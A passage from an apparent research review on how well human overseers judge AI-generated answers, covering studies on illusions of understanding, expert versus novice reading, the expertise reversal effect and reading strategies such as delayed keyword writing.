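Chromik and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations of an AI model's decisions give people an illusion of explanatory depth. Their participants, 40 in a supervised study and 107 online, had no technical background. They saw explanations of individual predictions, each showing how much every input raised or lowered the prediction. From these, they had to work out how the model behaved in general. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding.

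The result fits the illusion, since understanding several individual decisions can feel like understanding the whole model. But some of the fall in ratings may have come from rating the same thing twice, as it did for the people who copied out a text in the experiments by Meyers and colleagues. The explanations were also sets of numbers, so applying the result to several pages of prose is partly extrapolation.

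Melumad and Yun (2025) compared learning from AI summaries with learning from ordinary web links. In experiments with more than 10,000 participants in total, people learned about a practical topic, such as how to start a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had read an AI summary wrote sparser and less original advice, even when both groups had seen the same core facts. They also reported learning less deeply.

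That last finding counts against the simplest version of the borrowed-knowledge idea, which predicts that people who get knowledge easily from an AI will feel they know more. These people apparently noticed that they had learned less. They could still have overrated their knowledge, even though they rated it lower than the other group did. To find out, researchers would have to compare the ratings with scores on a test of understanding.

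In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) compared people's performance with their own estimates of it. They asked 246 people to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from a law school admission test with the help of ChatGPT. The participants scored about 3 points more than a comparison population who had worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. People with more technical knowledge of AI tended to judge their own performance less accurately.

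Estimating a test score is different from judging whether one has understood a text. But someone solving problems with an AI has to decide which of its suggestions to accept, so when she overestimates her score, she is partly overestimating how many of those suggestions were right. The study is therefore more relevant to overseers than most research on metacomprehension, though it can't show whether people were too sure of their own reasoning or ChatGPT's.

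### Does overrating one's understanding lead to wrong verdicts?

An overseer who overrates her understanding will accept more wrong answers only if her confidence makes her check less or accept more readily, and if the checks she skips would have exposed the errors. Rereading would not expose a falsehood about something unfamiliar to her. Knowing that she doesn't understand a passage therefore helps only if she can consult another source, such as a reference book or a colleague.

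Some evidence connects how well people think they understand something with their willingness to seek help. In the studies by Scharrer and colleagues, readers of simplified science articles felt less need to consult an expert. Students who judge their understanding more accurately also choose better what to study again, and learn more as a result. Studying again helps them because their material is correct, but an overseer who does the same with a wrong answer may only learn the mistake more thoroughly.

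In Glenberg and colleagues' study, students' sense of how well they understood was a poor guide to whether they had caught a contradiction. Self-rated knowledge also did little to predict how well participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study judged a model's answers. Neither result shows that feeling knowledgeable causes mistakes. Believing an answer could instead make a reader feel that she understands it, or a smooth text could produce both the belief and the feeling.

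The best way to separate these possibilities is to change how well people think they understand something and see whether their judgement changes too. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) did this with political opinions in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. They asked 198 Americans to rate how well they understood six policies, such as a flat tax and a carbon trading scheme, then to explain step by step how two of them worked. After they explained the policies, their average rating of their understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7.

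Their opinions also became slightly more moderate. The researchers measured extremity as the distance, from 0 to 3, between an opinion and the middle of a 7-point scale from "strongly against" to "strongly in favor". Among the 87 people who gave their opinions both before and after explaining, extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. These people might have felt obliged to sound more moderate after giving a poor explanation, so the other 111 gave their opinions only afterwards, and their extremity averaged 1.19.

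A second experiment tested whether any kind of hard thinking would have the same effect. Some participants explained how the policies worked, while others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing them. Only those who explained became more moderate. Listing reasons slightly lowered people's sense of understanding, mainly among those who couldn't think of any. Fernbach and colleagues point out that a reason can appeal to a value or feeling, so people can give one without knowing how the policy would work. In a third experiment, explaining also reduced donations to political groups.

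If these results held for AI answers, asking an overseer to explain how a recommendation worked would weaken unjustified approval, while asking why she approved of it would not. But later studies have not reproduced the effect on political opinions. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. As before, people said they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their opinions did not become more moderate.

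Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found that opinions were more extreme when people put their understanding into words. FORRT's replication database entry for *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* lists two replication attempts, both of which failed. In *I Know That I Know Nothing*, Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo tested a related idea, that reducing people's confidence in their understanding would weaken their prejudice against those with different political views. Their first preregistered experiment, with 296 participants, found no support for it.

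People can realise they understand something less well than they thought and still keep the same opinion of it. An overseer might likewise admit that she couldn't explain an answer and approve it anyway. Political opinions are hard to change, though, because they rest partly on values and loyalties, and someone can favour a tax because it seems fair without knowing how it works. An overseer is usually less attached to an AI's answer about a database, so she may be more willing to change her mind, but nobody in these studies had to judge whether a factual answer was right.

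Admitting ignorance can also change whom people listen to. Meyers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which they asked people for opinions on economic questions, such as how trade with China affects the American economy. After failing to explain the issue, people revised their opinions more when they learned what professional economists thought than when they learned that members of the public thought the same. This happened even when they had instead failed to explain how a helicopter takes off. People who had not tried to explain anything gave the economists' views no more weight than the public's.

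Recognizing the limits of her own understanding helps an overseer if she then turns to a human specialist. If she regards the AI as the expert, however, it could make her defer to the AI more and accept more of its wrong answers, even though she now judges her own understanding more accurately.

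## What experts see that non-experts cannot

An overseer who admits she can't judge an answer may pass it to a specialist. Besides knowing more facts, the specialist notices different things in a text and asks different questions about it. But specialists still miss errors, disagree with one another and are sometimes wrong where the AI is right.

### How experts read

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked physics students to sort textbook problems into groups. Undergraduates grouped problems by the objects in them, such as springs or sloping planes. Doctoral students grouped them by the principle needed to solve them, so a spring problem and a slope problem could go together if both required conservation of energy. An overseer who sees only springs and slopes may judge an AI's solution by how much it resembles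 others she remembers, so a solution that ignored friction on a rough slope could still look right to her.

In *Historical Problem Solving*, Wineburg (1991) had historians and school students think aloud while reading documents about the Battle of Lexington, where the American Revolutionary War began. The historians usually asked first who had written a document and why, then compared it with the others. The students tended to read each document as a collection of facts. Historians who did not specialise in American history asked the same questions as those who did. An AI answer is not written by an eyewitness or interested party, so an overseer would have to ask these questions about the sources it cites.

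Experts also know which facts matter. *LexPilot* (2026) showed real civil cases to eight law students and eight students without legal training for two minutes each, then asked them to describe each case from memory to a legal assistant. The two groups wrote messages of similar length, but the law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered key to the dispute, compared with 68.1% for the others. A tenant who leaves out a key fact may get advice that is correct for the case she described but wrong for her actual situation.

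The same kind of knowledge helps lawyers find faults in an answer. According to *LegalScope* (2026), weak AI answers about real cases cited plausible rules in fluent prose but relied on a rule that was too broad, left out a condition or added facts that nobody had supplied. A lawyer who knows the rule's conditions can see when one is missing.

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eyes of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates while they judged whether six short proofs were valid. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three proofs with clear mistakes, but the undergraduates did not. In one of these three, the fifth of nine lines claimed that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3.

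| | Mathematicians | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time spent on formulae | 45% | 55% |
| Eye movements between lines, per proof | 78.8 | 53.3 |
| Extra looks back at the previous line when a step needed a reason (nine-line proof) | 14.9 | 5.0 |
| Rejected the nine-line proof | 100% | 55% |

The two groups took about the same time overall, but the mathematicians spent more of it on the words, which contain most of a proof's logic, and moved back and forth more between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think they were looking for the unstated reason that connects one line to the next. The count of extra looks back is a rough measure of this search. Six of the proof's steps needed a reason and only two did not, so anyone who looked back more often in general would tend to score higher.

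A non-expert can copy an expert's eye movements, but she would still need to work out the unstated reason and decide whether it was sound. Telling her to check may not change how she reads. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences in eye movements between people told to check a proof and people told to understand it. This has not been tested with AI answers.

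### When experience improves judgement

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out when experience makes people experts, which matters for people who rate AI answers for a living. Daniel Kahneman had studied errors in judgement, while Gary Klein had studied people such as firefighters, who often make good decisions in seconds. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with feedback. Firefighters can often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast distant political events usually can't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether her intuition is sound.

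Someone who has rated 50 AI answers a day for two years may find that some errors come with cues, such as a reference that doesn't exist. But developers keep replacing their models, and a cue that worked for one model may be useless for the next, so the rater's work only partly meets the first condition.

It mostly fails the second, because she seldom learns which of the answers she approved were wrong. Her employer might tell her how often she agrees with other raters, but this would teach her to predict their opinions, including their mistakes. After two years she may be faster and more confident, but there is no reason to expect her sensitivity (d′) to have improved. This prediction is an extrapolation from other professions.

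A cardiologist who rates answers about heart disease has had years of feedback from her patients' recoveries and setbacks, so her intuition should help her judge the medical content. It may not help her catch mistakes that her colleagues rarely make, such as describing an invented clinical trial in perfect detail.

### Where expertise falls short

Experts can miss errors even in material they know very well. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, gave biology and history graduate students questions that contained mistakes, such as which US state the forty-niners searched for oil (they went to California for gold). The students knew to watch for errors. In their own field, they fell for fewer false questions and were less likely to repeat the errors later, but they still fell for some. They did so even when the mistakes were in bold and underlined, so they had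 probably not skipped over them.

People can also overrate their knowledge of a subject they once studied. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Fisher and Keil tested people for the illusion of explanatory depth. Those with more education judged themselves accurately on topics that were merely familiar to them, but overrated how well they could explain topics related to their university subject. Fisher and Keil attribute this to people not realising how much detail they had forgotten. An overseer with a twenty-year-old chemistry degree may therefore be too confident when she judges a chemistry answer. The finding may not apply to a chemist who uses that knowledge every week.

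Experts don't always agree on what counts as a good answer. In Inglis and Alcock's study, the 12 mathematicians split six to six over one proof, and five rejected another that earlier researchers had presented as a genuine proof. Some objected to the style, while others had mathematical objections, for example that a proof assumed too much about the number *e* without saying so. The mathematicians may have had different standards for how much a proof may leave out.

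Experts also don't always describe their own methods accurately. Some mathematicians say they skim a proof for its structure before checking the details. But those in the 2012 study were, on average, halfway through their reading time when they first looked at a proof's last line. One said afterwards that she typically scanned a proof first, although her eye movements showed otherwise. In *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (2018), Inglis and Alcock also found no evidence that mathematicians skimmed research papers. If a company bases its raters' instructions on how experts say they check, it may end up with a method the experts don't use.

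### The adjacent expert

An *adjacent expert* works in a neighbouring field and knows a subject's vocabulary but not its details. She may be the most natural person to ask, but both she and the person asking may be unaware of what she doesn't know.

Expertise in modern physics can be narrow. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. They estimate that a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while experts in adjacent specialties would take much longer. One problem concerns black holes, another a quantum system and a third the flow of a fluid over a plate. A specialist in one of these areas is unlikely to know the terminology of the other two.

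Two of the AI systems tested on the black-hole problem made a mistake that Chandra and colleagues think would have been obvious to an expert. Both systems took formulas from a published paper about five dimensions, although the problem had four. An expert in a neighboring field might look up the paper, see that the AI had copied the formulas correctly, and be reassured.

Searching the web does not make up for missing knowledge on difficult science questions. David Rein and colleagues tested this with GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises their results. Highly skilled people from outside the field spent over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access and got 34% right, where guessing would give 25%. Experts in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes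 they later recognised making.

These scores understate the gap in knowledge because some correct answers were lucky guesses. If people know the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guess the rest, their score will be *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*). On this simple model, the outsiders knew 12% of the answers and the experts 53%. The question writers made the questions hard to look up, so searching should help more with ordinary questions. The participants also had to find answers themselves, whereas an overseer has an answer and its reasoning to examine, which could help or mislead her.

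Adjacent experts may also defer to an AI too easily. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, discussed in the first section, asked its near-experts and deep experts to reconsider cases where they and a language model disagreed about whether a passage was relevant. Both groups insisted on their own answer about 15 to 17% of the time. In the remaining cases, the near-experts adopted the model's answer significantly more often, while the deep experts tended to treat the disagreement as a matter of opinion. The study had only five experts, and the deep experts were judging answers to questions they had written, so they may have held firmer views about what was relevant.

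### Lay and professional judgements of AI answers

An early comparison of expert and lay judgements used answers from GPT-3, a model now several generations old. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired specialists in seven fields to choose the better of two answers and explain why. They compared 50 of these explanations with 50 by non-specialist raters from an earlier project. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the non-specialists 20 times. Completeness decided the choice for 12 specialists and 6 non-specialists. The non-specialists more often favoured answers for being short or specific. But ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups. The two groups judged different questions, which could account for some of the differences.

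Completeness matters because AI answers often fail by leaving things out. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored Google's AI Overviews on medical questions against physician-written lists of points. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) points out that patients get no sign of such gaps.

Physicians can also say in advance which errors to look for. A general check found no false information in 93.4% of the overviews. But for 2,065 questions, physicians had listed specific false or potentially harmful claims that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one of them. One was that monitoring blood levels every two weeks was enough for a drug that could become toxic within days. A non-expert could look for that error using the physicians' list, though she could not have written it herself.

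Without such help, lay readers tend to accept most medical answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 96 people short answers by GPT-3 and by doctors without telling them the source. Participants judged 95% of the AI answers to be valid when physicians had rated them accurate, and 87% when physicians had rated them less accurate. They judged 81% of the doctors' answers to be valid. Treating the less accurate AI answers as wrong gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about −1.4, a strong bias towards acceptance. But some of those answers were only doubtful, so accepting them was not always a mistake.

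A newer but much smaller study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), fits this pattern. Ten laypeople gave uniformly favourable ratings to medical answers from several models, with little difference between models. The ChatGPT answers that five physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand.

In law, *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) found that laypeople were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know which was which. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since the model's advice may have been good. But pleasing language is a poor guide to legal quality. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examiners praised their style and language but gave every model zero points for its use of legal provisions.

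Professionals do not reliably find errors either. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot answers to medical questions and asked medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers to mark the sections that contained errors. Individual reviewers marked only about 21% of the faulty sections that the study eventually identified with the help of medical experts, and the rate was low in all three groups. Reviewers also rated each answer as a whole, and most of the longer answers with the highest possible average rating had at least one faulty section.

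The medical experts who made the later judgements had an easier task because they saw only sections that a person or an AI checker had flagged as suspect, and they could read comments explaining why. Even so, they said they needed more research in 12% of their judgements, and when two of them judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time. Recognising an error that someone has pointed out seems much easier than finding it in a mostly correct answer.

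Evaluators who report more errors do not always have better judgement. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared evaluators at three levels of experience, who looked for false information in 70 chatbot answers about medicines and 70 answers by physicians.

| Evaluator | Chatbot answers flagged | Physicians' answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| Advanced | 32.9% | 7.1% |
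| Expert | 55.7% | 17.1% |

The expert flagged the most answers of both kinds, and the advanced evaluator flagged fewer chatbot answers than the beginner. Without an independent record of the errors, we can't tell from these figures whether the expert recognised more errors or was stricter.

Expertise may matter less for ranking AI systems than for judging single answers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that two experts comparing the same AI answers disagreed on 50.1% of items. Yet experts and ordinary online workers ranked the models in the same order, probably because individual disagreements average out over many answers. An overseer approving a single answer doesn't benefit from that averaging.

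### When the expert's answer is wrong

Researchers usually measure an AI's accuracy by comparing its answers with an expert's. This works less well as AI improves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval, but Chandra and colleagues at first thought it had failed several more. When they went back to the specialists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. In each case, the corrected solution matched the AI's.

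Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time and the expert's reference answer 94% of the time, and their errors are independent. Among the disagreements in which one of them is right, the chance that it is the AI is

$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.06}{0.98 \times 0.06 + 0.02 \times 0.94} \approx 0.76.$$

If the AI were right only 70% of the time, the chance would be about 13%. The same expert's objection is therefore strong evidence that a weak AI's answer is wrong, but when the AI is very strong, it is mainly a reason for both sides to check their work.

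Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem in widely used tests. Physicists reviewed 152 apparent AI errors on three tests drawn from public sources and judged only four to be real AI mistakes. The rest came from flawed questions, wrong reference answers or faulty grading. One grading program gave no credit for *P*/(3√6), although it equals the reference answer, √6*P*/18. The physicists reviewed only questions that one model had failed on every attempt. Flaws in a test are most likely to show up in such questions, so the figures don't mean that most of the tests' questions were bad.

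Tests written by specialists had problems too. The reviewers fixed 29 of 50 questions about condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids, and removed one. After these changes, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

These reviews still relied on experts to recognise ambiguous questions and wrong solutions. When an AI and a specialist disagree, a non-expert usually can't tell which to believe. Their agreement doesn't prove them right either, particularly if the specialist used AI to reach her answer, as some contributors to TheoPhysEval did. A shared error would cause no disagreement, so nobody would have a reason to look for it.

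## Why explanations that help novices can hinder people who know more

An overseer who can't follow an AI's answer can ask it to define its terms and explain every step. The same explanation may hinder a specialist, even if it seems she could ignore the parts she already knows. Research on teaching has found that extra explanation can make knowledgeable people learn less. Psychologists call this the *expertise reversal effect*. Help that benefits novices stops helping, or does harm, as their knowledge grows.

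### How help becomes a burden

The usual explanation comes from *cognitive load theory*, which concerns the demands a task makes on working memory. According to Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, working memory can process only a few pieces of information at once. People get around this limit with *schemas*, organised knowledge in long-term memory that they can handle as a single piece. For example, someone who already knows that 25 × 4 is 100 finds 25 × 25 × 4 much easier.

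The theory distinguishes two kinds of load. *Intrinsic load* is the effort of understanding the subject, such as seeing how one step leads to the next. *Extraneous load* is effort that doesn't help, such as comparing a diagram with a caption that repeats it. Both use the same limited working memory, and the same explanatory note can cause either kind, depending on the reader.

Suppose someone asks an AI how likely it is that a patient who tests positive for a disease has it. The test detects 90% of people who have the disease but wrongly flags 9% of people who don't, and 1% of the population has the disease. The AI defines each term, then works through an example with 1,000 people. Ten have the disease, and nine of them test positive. About 89 of the other 990 also test positive. So nine of the 98 people with positive results have the disease, or about 9%.

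Without the notes, a novice would have to remember three percentages, work out what each is a percentage of, and search for a way to combine them. The notes do this for her, so she can concentrate on why the chance is so low.

An epidemiologist may know a quicker method. Ill people are ten times as likely as healthy people to test positive, so she multiplies the original odds of 1 to 99 by ten and gets 10 to 99, which is again about 9%. She could check the result in seconds, but with the notes she has to read through definitions she already knows and a method she doesn't use, then check that the two methods agree. This extra work tells her nothing new about the patient.

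### Evidence from teaching

Slava Kalyuga, Paul Ayres, Paul Chandler and John Sweller reviewed such findings in 2003. In one series of experiments, trainee electricians at first learned most from circuit diagrams with explanations built in. After more training, they learned most from the diagrams alone.

Kalyuga describes a later experiment with extracts from Shakespeare's plays. Novices learned better when each line came with a modern translation and explanatory notes, while Shakespeare experts did better with the original text alone. Experts who received the notes reported a higher mental load. They couldn't help checking the notes against their own interpretations, which distracted them from the play.

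Danielle McNamara, Walter Kintsch and colleagues found a related effect in 1996 with school students who read science texts. Some versions spelled out how the ideas were connected, and others left readers to infer the connections. Students who knew little about the subject did better with the explicit text. Those who knew more formed a better understanding of the subject (a "situation model") from the least explicit version, as measured by tasks requiring inference or problem-solving, but they didn't remember the text itself any better.

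McNamara and colleagues argue that a full explanation harms knowledgeable readers by leaving them too little to do, because gaps in a text make them think harder to supply the missing connections. Under cognitive load theory, the harm comes from giving these readers too much to do. If McNamara and colleagues are right, shortening the notes for a specialist might not be enough, and she might do better working out some steps herself.

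A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, summarised in Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support (d = 0.505), while those with a lot did better with less (d = 0.428). If scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen novice with more support would outscore one with less about 64% of the time, and a knowledgeable learner with less support would outscore one with more about 62% of the time.

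Averaging could easily hide these opposite effects. In a study with equal numbers of both kinds of learner, the average benefit of more support would be only about 0.04, so the researchers might conclude that support made no difference.

The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Few of the studies took place in primary schools. Learning and the Brain also points out that both knowledge and support vary by degrees, so a teacher can't work out from the averages exactly when to remove help.

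Experts usually outperform novices even when given explanations that hinder them. Suppose novices score 40 without notes and 60 with them, while specialists score 90 without and 80 with. The notes help the novices and hinder the specialists, but the specialists score higher in both conditions. According to Kalyuga, this is the usual pattern even when the effect fully reverses. When the groups differ less in knowledge, the notes may only stop helping those who know more. "Expertise" in these studies means knowing more than other learners about a particular task, and few of the participants were professional experts.

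### Learning a subject and checking an answer

The main objection to applying these results to oversight is that the studies, like most research on reading, measured how much people learned from a text, not how well they checked it. An explanation can help readers learn but make them worse at checking.

Suppose the patient in the earlier example went to the clinic because she already had symptoms, and that 30% of people with those symptoms have the disease. Her chance of being ill after a positive test is then about 81%, not 9%. The AI did the arithmetic correctly but started from the wrong percentage. A novice who follows the notes learns a sound method, so a study of learning would count the notes as a success, but the novice may also become more willing to approve a wrong answer.

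The objection also applies to specialists. The Shakespeare experts learned less because they kept checking the notes, but overseers are supposed to check. Notes that slow an epidemiologist down might help her notice the wrong starting figure, or they might distract her with arithmetic that was never in doubt. The teaching studies can't show which is more likely, so applying the reversal to oversight is still an extrapolation.

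Studies of AI advice show why responses to both correct and wrong advice have to be measured. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations led people to accept more correct advice but not to reject more wrong advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found improvements in both on problems from a law school admission test. Neither result shows whether explanations affect experts and novices differently.

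### Does the reversal appear with AI explanations?

The clearest reversal comes from *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), in which 30 people built a house in Minecraft with an AI teammate that gathered materials. The study compared three conditions: no explanation of the AI's behaviour, a short phrase about what it was doing, and a diagram of the rules it used to decide. The researchers divided the players into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built the house alone.

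Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the diagram didn't help them. Experts took longer when they had explanations. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts could already predict the AI well enough, so paying attention to the explanations slowed them more than it helped. Yet players in both groups rated the AI as more intelligent with the diagram than without explanations. Asking overseers which format they prefer may therefore not reveal that the format slows them down.

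This small study measured building speed, and its players had to read while they acted. An overseer can usually stop and think, and she may be willing to spend longer if she catches more errors. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) found a similar trend among experienced players of another game, but no significant difference in their mental load. The explanations may have interrupted their coordination with the AI rather than overloading them.

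Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine and 106 radiologists. Each doctor received a suggested diagnosis with every chest X-ray, sometimes with arrows pointing to the relevant area. The arrows raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. The radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which could have been chance. They were already so accurate that they had little room to improve, and the arrows seemed to help them considerably on the hardest case.

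The arrows thus helped radiologists less, if at all, but did not harm them. Every suggested diagnosis was correct, so a doctor could score 100% by always agreeing. The study therefore shows that the arrows made non-radiologists more willing to accept good advice, but not whether they would also have accepted more bad advice.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, factory inspectors and non-experts looked for defective products with an AI's help. Explanations raised accuracy, averaged across defective and sound products, by 7.7 points for the inspectors and 6.3 for the non-experts. This measure does penalise accepting everything, and it shows no reversal, since the inspectors if anything gained slightly more.

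*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 laypeople. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by mentioning the student's effort rather than talent. An AI's verdict was right 80% of the time. The table shows how often participants' answers matched the AI's, including when they hadn't seen its verdict, with d′ and c calculated from the group averages.

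| Group | What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | No AI advice | 75% | 52% | 0.63 | −0.36 |
| | Verdict only | 79% | 66% | 0.41 | −0.62 |
| | Verdict and written reasons | 84% | 75% | 0.34 | −0.84 |
| Laypeople | No AI advice | 78% | 54% | 0.67 | −0.43 |
| | Verdict only | 87% | 76% | 0.42 | −0.90 |
| | Verdict and written reasons | 89% | 80% | 0.37 | −1.02 |

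Written reasons made both tutors and laypeople more likely to accept a verdict, but there was no sign that the reasons helped either group tell right verdicts from wrong ones. The reasons had no reliable effect on overall accuracy, and both groups stayed below the 80% they would have scored by accepting every verdict. When shown only the verdict, tutors accepted fewer wrong verdicts than laypeople did. This difference was no longer reliable when both groups also saw reasons, so the explanations may have made the tutors less sceptical.

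Without AI, however, the tutors were no more accurate than the laypeople. Everyone had also just completed a short course on effective praise, so the study compared professional background more than knowledge of the task. The study is therefore a weak test of the reversal effect.

Bird identification provides a better measure of expertise. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) used a screening test to divide 136 people into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Participants named the bird in each of 12 photographs, then saw an AI's identification with an explanation and answered again. Half of the identifications and half of the explanations were wrong. For some people the explanation was a description of the bird, and for others it was three similar photographs.

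Non-experts scored 49% after correct descriptions and 43% after incorrect ones. With photographs, they scored 49% and 37%. Experts were better at keeping a correct answer when the AI contradicted it, but good explanations could mislead them too. When the AI named the wrong species and showed three photographs that were all of that species, experts who had first answered correctly kept their answer only 29% of the time. They kept it 57% of the time when the photographs didn't match the AI's identification.

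The experts apparently took mismatched photographs as a sign that something was wrong, while consistent ones made the mistake look well supported. An AI answer in prose could mislead them in the same way if its explanation fitted its conclusion. But everyone in the study saw explanations, so the study can't show whether experts would have done better without them.

Other results don't fit a simple reversal either. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026), advice from a language model affected experts' and novices' performance similarly. Changes in pupil size suggested that the advice added less to experts' mental load than to novices', although cognitive load theory might lead us to expect the opposite. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that short explanations by human experts helped learners who had started with higher scores, while longer AI-written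 ones were no better than learning alone. Knowledgeable people may benefit from a brief explanation that gives them something they don't already have.

### Fitting the help to the overseer

If the effect carries over to oversight, no single format will suit everyone who checks an answer, because novices will be lost without details that specialists will waste some effort reading. The Minecraft study supports this prediction only for speed. There is little evidence yet that specialists catch more errors when an AI explains less.

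Overseers also differ in their experience with AI, as distinct from their knowledge of the subject. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations persuaded people without AI experience to switch to a wrong suggestion 73% of the time, and people with experience 37% of the time. Bar charts misled the experienced group more often than written explanations did. A company that adapted its explanations only to job titles would miss this difference.

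Teaching research also suggests that help should fade as an overseer learns the domain. Kalyuga describes university students who kept journals about a psychology course. Prompts helped them at first, but by the second half of the semester students with prompts learned no more than those without, and put less effort into their journals. In a follow-up, researchers gradually removed the prompts for some students as each one improved. These students did better than those who kept the prompts throughout.

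When an AI answer is for a specialist, it would be sensible to remove definitions and background first. The sources, data and calculations should stay, because even a specialist needs them to check the answer. The epidemiologist already knows what a false positive is, but she still needs to see that the AI used 1%. Because a reader can be an expert on one answer and not on the next, the definitions and background should return when the topic changes.

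Fading explanations requires finding out what the overseer knows. *ExPerT* (2026) presents a system that estimates a user's expertise from the wording of her questions and how she types, then adapts the answer. Such a system would save her from choosing a format, but a wrong estimate could remove an explanation she needed. A short test would measure her knowledge more directly.

An overseer also doesn't necessarily learn a domain by approving answers in it. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) found signs that people learned when an AI gave an explanation and left the decision to them, but not when it also recommended a decision. Most AI answers include both an explanation and a recommendation. Mistaken explanations can also teach mistaken reasoning, as *Don't Be Fooled* (2025) found in an experiment with 160 people. An employer should therefore test the overseer before removing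 the notes, using cases whose correct answers come from a source other than the AI.

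## Measures that change how the overseer reads

An overseer can read the same answer differently, for example by writing keywords from memory, explaining each paragraph to herself, or forming an opinion before she sees the AI's. Some of these measures help her judge how well she has understood the answer, while others are meant to help her catch errors. The difference matters because a reader can accurately judge that she understands a passage that is false. Most of the reading research concerns only judgements of understanding.

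### Writing keywords after a delay

Readers become much better at telling which texts they understood if they write a few keywords for each text after a delay. In *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts*, Thiede, Anderson and Therriault (2003) gave 66 students six encyclopedia texts of roughly 1,100 to 1,600 words. One group read all six, then wrote five keywords that captured the essence of each. Another group wrote keywords straight after each text, and a third wrote none. The students then rated their understanding of each text and took a test on it.

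*Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* (Engelen, Camp and colleagues, 2018) gives the relative accuracy (gamma) in that study as 0.27 without keywords and about 0.70 with delayed ones. Students therefore ranked about 64% of untied pairs of texts correctly without keywords and 85% with delayed ones. Immediate keywords brought no such gain.

Just after reading, a student can produce keywords even for a text she barely followed, because its words are still active in her memory. After reading several more texts, she has to retrieve them from long-term memory, where a poorly understood text has left little. She can use the difficulty of retrieving them as a clue to how well she understood the text. But *The Effects of Comprehension-Test Expectancies on Metacomprehension Accuracy* (Griffin, Wiley and Thiede, 2019) cites an earlier study in which readers who only delayed their judgements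 became no more accurate.

The students in the 2003 experiment then chose texts to reread before a second test. The table gives their average scores.

| Group | First test, texts they chose to reread | First test, other texts | Second test, reread texts | Second test, other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed keywords | 27% | 78% | 71% | 67% |
| Immediate keywords | 43% | 49% | 51% | 46% |
| No keywords | 44% | 55% | 57% | 60% |

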